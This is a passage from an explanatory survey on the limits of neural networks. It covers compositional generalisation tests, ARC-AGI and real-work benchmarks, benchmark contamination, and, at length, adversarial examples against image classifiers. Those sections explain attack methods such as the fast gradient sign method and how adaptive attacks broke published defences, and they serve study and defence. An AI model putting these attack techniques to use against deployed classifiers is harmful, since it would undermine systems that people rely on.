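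Rapaport also doubts that an adequate model has to be complete. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and an agent that tried to take in everything would be unable to act. To be useful, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not a mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never demanded perfection, and that current mathematics can't model even a parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it is still a claim about what people can model explicitly, and engineers can train a network to do things that they can't describe in equations.

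Despite his criticism, Rapaport thought that statistical learning alone would probably not be enough for general intelligence, and that systems such as ChatGPT only appeared to understand. He expected progress from combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore doesn't establish impossibility, but it does identify a real gap in the theory, since no general theorem guarantees that a trained network will keep working as the world changes. They also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots can handle long messages, and almost any long message is a sequence absent from their training data. The more interesting prediction is that machines will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which only experiments can test.

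## How do today's systems do on problems new to them?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn questioned whether neural networks could recombine familiar parts in new ways, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by arguing that minds build thoughts out of reusable parts according to rules, much as a grammar builds sentences. A network that only associates inputs with outputs has no such rules, they argued, so there is no reason to expect it to have this ability.

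### Learning to jump twice

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes three decades of experiments on the prediction as inconclusive. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised a cleaner test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It uses a miniature language of movement commands. For example, a network has to translate "jump twice and run" into JUMP JUMP RUN.

The results depend on which commands the researchers hold back for the test. If they hold back a random sample, the training data still include every word in many similar commands. In a harder version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", and the test contains commands such as "jump twice". Baroni's 2019 review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, reported that recurrent networks averaged 100% on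 the random version and 12.5% on the harder one. Convolutional networks did better on the harder version, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

A person who learns an invented adjective, "daxy", can use it at once in any number of sentences. Lake and Baroni thought that a network that cannot do this must be trained on each word in many combinations, which would help explain why networks need so much training data.

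In 2023 Lake and Baroni partly reversed their verdict. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of miniature languages in which the same words kept changing their meanings, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings. It had to work out each language from a few examples and then interpret new combinations. On a test with invented words, people gave the expected answer about 80% of the time. The network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes. It also solved the "jump twice" problem almost perfectly, but still failed when the answers were longer than any in its training.

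So a network can learn to recombine parts without built-in symbolic rules if its training requires that skill. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that a network might implement a system of rules, and a defender could say that training produced such a system. The defender could then keep Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind but would have to give up the prediction about networks.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

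In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a similar challenge to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping and Blocks World.

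The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to write out less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. When a critic suggested that the models had already memorized this method, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result.

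Critics objected that the models had run out of space for their answers. At five tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take more than 160,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing them. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. The models could evidently produce the method, but it appears in many textbooks, so the test doesn't show that they could have discovered it.

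Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple researchers replied that the models had already failed on smaller puzzles that could be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes new tests of both puzzles. Models given only solvable versions of River Crossing handled more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still stumbled at around eight disks, or 255 moves, even when they could work in stages. A lack of space therefore explains only part of the collapse. Accumulated errors may explain some of the rest, since even a 1% error rate per move would spoil most runs of 255 moves.

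All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Newer models have been tested on much less familiar puzzles in a series called ARC-AGI.

### ARC-AGI, from coloured grids to games

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule, such as "fill every enclosed area", and apply it to a new grid.

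Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024) said that the best GPT models took four years to improve from 0% to 5% on the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, but not on the puzzles used for scoring. Chain of thought made the difference, and models that answered without it still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026, as one might expect from the limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

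ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to infer. In the organisers' tests, at least two people solved each puzzle, while the average participant solved roughly 60% of them. The first two rows of the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. The foundation also reported the third row, and the last comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

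| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, competition winner | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with extra software by Poetiq | December 2025 | 54% | about $30 |
| Fields Model, competition winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | – |

Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, so the last score does not depend on access to the largest commercial models. Four teams passed 85%.

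ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out what their actions do and what the goal is. The organisers tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline.

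The first scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often identified the effect of an action but failed to infer the general rule, or misidentified a game as a different one from their training data.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With similar settings, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. People are still cheaper, since the best run cost about $19,000 and the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

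Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail on unfamiliar problems like these games. But the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. For these reasons, ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method. Its results are misleading if a model's training data included the problems or their answers, which researchers call contamination.

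Keeping the scored puzzles secret reduces this problem but does not remove it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's working still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize believed this was raising scores, but could not tell by how much or whether it was deliberate. By the time of Astra's result, developers had also had six months to study the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so the format may have been familiar even if the games in the test were not.

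Contamination was more blatant in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used since 2024 to compare models. Each problem gives a model a real bug report and the faulty program, and hidden tests determine whether the model's fix works. The bug reports and original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recite parts of the problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix for a problem from its identification number alone.

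OpenAI also audited 138 of the problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests rejected correct repairs that differed in some detail | 35.5% |
| Tests required features that the description did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

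In one case, the tests required a function named get_annotation. The description didn't include that name, so a correct repair would fail unless the programmer happened to choose that name.

Faulty tests lower models' scores and leaked answers raise them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%, even if all the other problems were sound. The best models had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can raise its score mainly by remembering details such as the name get_annotation, so OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

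Landgrebe and Smith use the audit in a broader case against benchmarks. They cite an experiment in which researchers hid the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from commercial models, and the models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. On a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target.

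Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test partly built from private programs, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it was also designed to be harder. They are less careful when they attribute good benchmark results in general to overlap with the training data. When a test overlaps with the training data, a high score could reflect memorization or ability, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

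### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude found the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had a proof before then, so the answer could not have leaked.

A problem this famous attracts many false proofs, and a language model can write a very persuasive one. But Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement at the top means what they think it means, but the statement is a tiny part of the text. The original proof ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they certified it the next day after several independent checks.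 Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate computer checks, which also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Claude had learned a great deal of existing mathematics, and the proof presumably draws on it, as any human mathematician's proof would. A single proof also doesn't establish a success rate, because it leaves out the problems that people and models tried and failed to solve.

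*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated those mistakes.

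Landgrebe and Smith published their essay six weeks before the Riemann proof, and their account of benchmark scores can't explain the proof. They could still reply by distinguishing complex systems from what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Mathematics belongs with the logic systems, so on their view success there implies little about open-ended situations. The obvious test is to give models ordinary work.

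### Ordinary work

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather the necessary context and use tools. The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

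In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also struggled to identify the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

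The Remote Labor Index supports the same conclusion across a wider range of jobs. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best system did so on 2.5% when the index first appeared.

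Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks suggest more progress than this. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and calibrate them against earlier models rather than people. Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks, as schools teach to the test.

Failing to meet Epoch's standard does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Most people would also fail without training for the job. A capable new employee would learn the job over several months, but the study did not let the models learn the job this way. Still, the results count against inferring from the Riemann proof that a model can do any intellectual work an expert can.

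### Dividing the credit

All the systems in these results had more than a neural network. They could write and run programs, store notes, try again after a failure or consult a proof checker, and some had a person guiding them. A sceptic about networks alone can therefore ask how much of the success is due to the network.

The ARC-AGI-3 results allow an unusually direct comparison because ARC Prize tests models with two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to save. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Faisal gives the scores for the two newer models below.

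| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter gives the network back its own earlier reasoning. It contains no knowledge of the games and doesn't choose any moves, but without it the model loses most of its reasoning after every turn. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the harness too much credit when it draws the conclusion in its title from the first row. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved because it could keep its reasoning, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

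Changing the model matters at least as much as changing the harness, because a harness can preserve good reasoning but the model has to produce it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

Other kinds of software contribute more than memory. Poetiq's program has Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them against the examples and revise them. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, then pass them to another copy for revision. For the games, the copies keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder attributes the results to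 many design and training choices, none of them decisive.

Trial and error works well when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With 500 attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. But if the chance per attempt is one in a trillion, all 500 will almost certainly fail. The checker, whether it is Lean or a set of example grids, can only reject bad proposals, so the network still has to produce good ones reasonably often.

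In 2025 ARC Prize proposed that AI could already automate a task reliably if the model contained enough knowledge of the subject and the task provided feedback that a program could verify. This may be why AI's record is so much better in mathematics than in office work. A proof provides such feedback, as does a game that shows when a level is complete. No program can verify that a research plan is interesting, so a model has to rely on its own judgement, which Epoch found to be poor.

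Networks also produce some of the symbolic machinery themselves. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation to track positions, rules and planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to handle fights and moving guards. These results support Marcus's long-standing argument that networks need to work with explicit symbols, although he wanted engineers to supply the symbolic part and here a trained network wrote it as needed.

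CompressARC, one of the prize-winning entries of 2025, uses little besides a neural network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. That score is modest, but it suggests that gradient descent doesn't always need many examples.

Human direction is harder to measure. Marcus stresses Alpöge's guidance, but Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has repeated the work without a mathematician, so the size of his contribution is unknown. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, nobody told Astra the goal. But each game had one for it to find, whereas a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking. ARC Prize plans to test something closer to that in ARC-AGI-4, which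 it hopes to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

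## Why can a small, deliberate change defeat an accurate network?

Image classifiers provided the first clear demonstration that an accurate network can fail against someone looking for its mistakes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. A network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples.

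Random noise does far less harm than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small network get every digit wrong. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still got 51% of them right.

Different networks can share weak spots, though Szegedy and colleagues had expected these to be accidents of each network's training. Pictures that they altered to fool one network with two hidden layers also fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while slightly stronger random noise never did. Some altered pictures even fooled networks trained on separate data. An opponent can therefore practise on a substitute network and then attack a system without knowing its weights.

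### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first widely accepted explanation, which is that a weighted sum of many inputs can change a lot even if each input changes very little.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, and an opponent can change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The opponent raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, so all the changes push the score the same way:

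3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. A picture made of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score within 0.16 of zero about two-thirds of the time, so the deliberate change of 0.96 could easily reverse the classifier's decision.

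When its input changes only slightly, a deep network often behaves much like a single weighted sum. Backpropagation can calculate how the error depends on each pixel, just as it does for each weight. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used one such step to change a leading network's label for a photograph, altering each pixel by about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. On handwritten digits, with a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel, the method raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

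Such a crude method probably works so well because networks are nearly linear. A purely linear classifier was just as vulnerable, and its error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. But linearity doesn't explain why training produces such vulnerable networks. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can keep its output constant under small changes to any training picture, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

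### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes. Researchers first fix a perturbation budget, the set of changes an opponent may make. The most common budget lets each pixel value change by at most ε. Another limits the straight-line distance between the old and new pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network gets right whatever permitted change the opponent makes.

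Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a contest:

minimise, over the weights, the average over examples of [ the maximum, over permitted changes δ, of the loss on x + δ ]

The attacker chooses the change that most increases the current network's error, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by taking repeated small steps that increase the error. After each step, they move any value that has gone past the allowed limit back to that limit. The network then trains on the altered picture with its correct label.

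In the linear example, the most an opponent can move the score is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If only 100 of the weights were nonzero, the opponent could move it by just 0.03. Adversarial training therefore penalises a network for relying on thousands of weakly informative inputs.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether their approximation was missing much worse changes. For several pictures, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses were all similar. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10. They found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

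### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples, which look like nonsensical mistakes, exploit patterns that really do predict the label. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. The paper calls a pattern a non-robust feature if a small change to the input can reverse it.

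They tested this by altering and relabelling photographs. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person would still clearly see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
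|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% |
| Altered so that each category always becomes the same other one | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the last row, a network that had learned the visible shapes would have called every dog a cat, so the new network must have learned to recognise real cats from the faint patterns alone. Those patterns also help to explain why attacks transfer, since different networks trained on similar pictures tend to find the same patterns.

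Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that carry no useful patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues also doubted how meaningful the patterns are. They used the same kind of altered pictures to train networks by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features were at worst 31% as useful as complete pictures, compared with 79% for the robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of learning. But some adversarial changes contain recognisable content. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the changes that many networks produced for the same picture, which revealed shapes such as a frog.

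Marcus said in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* that such failures happen because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". The relabelling experiment is compatible with this, but it suggests more specifically that the network has learned something true about the pictures, and that nothing in its training indicated that people care only about the patterns they can see.

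### Errors close to every picture

Another explanation is the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions was on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

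In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to any given equator, so even a small region of errors comes close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error that holds for any classifier. The limit is roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which the area under a bell curve equals the error rate.

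| Error rate on the sphere | z | Limit on average distance in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2 | 0.23 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest one, so a test on random inputs can be almost useless as evidence of how a network will perform against an opponent.

The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and this task has an easy perfect solution, which is to measure each point's distance from the centre. One network in the study, which used squaring units, learned the task perfectly when it had enough data.

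Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that adversarial examples are unavoidable if the images in a category are spread thinly enough over the space of all possible images and the classifier assigns that category no more than half the space. Real photographs probably don't meet the first condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier exists if each category occupies its own small region and these regions are far enough apart.

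Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the geometric theory by shrinking the same photographs to many resolutions. As resolution increased, each category filled an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what the proofs of inevitability assume. Attacks still became easier, including those that aimed for one particular wrong label. The experiments could not separate two possible causes, the data's geometry and the design of the networks. Zhao also treats the geometric theorems as a warning rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

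### The cost of robust learning

A robust classifier might exist but take too much computation to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructed a task for which this is true of a broad class of algorithms. A linear classifier quickly learns the ordinary version of the task. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. But any method that uses only approximate averages over the data, as most common learning methods do, needs exponentially many of those averages to find it. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derived a similar result for all efficient algorithms from a standard cryptographic assumption.

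Both tasks are artificial, so they don't establish that photographs are equally hard. Guerzhoy's reasoning about learning human behaviour applies here too. Human vision is mostly robust to small changes, which is some evidence that photographs are not as hard.

Robustness may also require larger networks. About n parameters (weights and biases) are usually enough to fit n training examples, each with d input numbers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly, so that the output never changes much faster than the input, requires about n × d parameters. For 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters.

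The law also covers smaller networks. The steepest slope L of a network with p parameters must be at least about √(nd/p), so the minimum for a network with 60,000 parameters is about 28 times the minimum for one with 47 million.

The proof assumes the labels are partly random. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it matches random labels poorly. The chance that a given smooth function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring slower-growing factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L².

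The figure of 47 million comes from counting every pixel as a separate dimension, but pictures of digits vary in far fewer ways. In a comparison they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke assumed 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion.

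These estimates depend on an assumption about how the data are spread out. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption, about n parameters may be enough. The law sets only a minimum, and a network that exceeds it can still be brittle.

### Features that share neurons

A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features of its input if only a few are present at a time. Each feature has its own direction, a particular pattern of activity across the units, and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

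An opponent can exploit the overlaps. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with those for 50 unrelated features. If an ordinary picture contains two of those features at full strength, they add 0.2 to the evidence for a cat, an amount the network can learn to ignore. But an opponent who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a real cat would.

In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial changes more than tripled as features began to share units. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced this sharing in such networks. An indirect measure suggested that it did the same in a standard image classifier. They could not alter the sharing directly in that classifier, so they could not test whether less sharing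 would make it more robust.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to predict the best attack on small networks from the arrangement of their features. Attacks found by trial closely matched the predictions. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The evidence for full-sized classifiers is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it consists of correlations with overlaps in the final layer.

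Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. It can't be the only cause, because the linear classifier that confused 3s with 7s had no hidden features that could be in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues more cautiously call superposition sufficient but not necessary.

### Why so many defences failed

Many defences did well in their designers' tests but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed around how the defence works. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so an attack that follows the gradient finds a gradient of zero and stops, even though the network is as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient without it, then check which of the resulting pictures still fool the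 full system. If a defence adds random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Shafahi and colleagues describe how Anish Athalye and others broke a group of defences from a single 2018 conference. Some of these defences compressed the picture, others added randomness, and one, Defense-GAN, used a second network to rebuild the picture without the fine noise that most attacks relied on. According to *Malevolent Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM, Defense-GAN held up for a while, until another team defeated it with larger-scale distortions.

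An attacker acts after the defence is in place and needs to find only one permitted change that works, while the defender has to block them all. An attack may fail only because it is weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several strong attacks, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. Using the same attacks makes results comparable, but an attack designed for a particular defence may still succeed more often.

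Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change within a given distance of a particular picture can alter the network's answer. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original picture changes the mixture of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of σz, where σ is the strength of the noise and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the winning answer's share of the vote. If σ is 0.25 and the winning answer gets 99% of the vote, z is 2.33 and the distance is about 0.58.

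This guarantee holds against every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented yet. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, three times the distance the guarantee covers. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote comes from a sample of noisy copies. And it ensures only that changes within the distance won't alter the network's answer, which may already be wrong.

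### How robust are the best image classifiers?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% in 2017 to about 74% under AutoAttack, which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. On ImageNet, where the allowed changes were half as large, Chang Liu and colleagues reached about 60% in 2023. Newer networks have probably improved on both figures.

| | CIFAR-10 (2024) | ImageNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|
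| Largest change to each value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy | 74% | 60% |
| The same network's accuracy on ordinary pictures | 94% | 79% |
| Best accuracy of networks trained without attacks | over 99% | about 91% |

Robust networks lose some ordinary accuracy, which makes sense if adversarial training stops them from using faint but informative patterns. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that this loss is not necessarily bad, because the lower accuracy may be a more realistic measure of a network's vision if people want it to see as they do.

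Scaling up makes networks more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews evidence that larger networks are generally more robust on ImageNet, and that robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with both network size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. This is partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people, so the original label may no longer be right. The remaining gap between networks and people is therefore smaller than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

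But these figures apply only to the chosen budget. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting its colours can change every pixel by much more than 8/255 without confusing a person. Some colour shifts have cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Other attacks change a small area a lot. For example, a brightly coloured sticker made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. Training against one kind of change can also cause a different weakness. A team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found that robust networks seem more likely than ordinary ones to give the same answer for completely different pictures.

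### Does universality force brittleness?

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, connects both sceptical arguments by claiming that universality itself makes brittleness unavoidable. Yao argues that any universal approximator powerful enough to be useful must have "catastrophic" inputs almost everywhere, where a tiny change in the input drastically changes the output.

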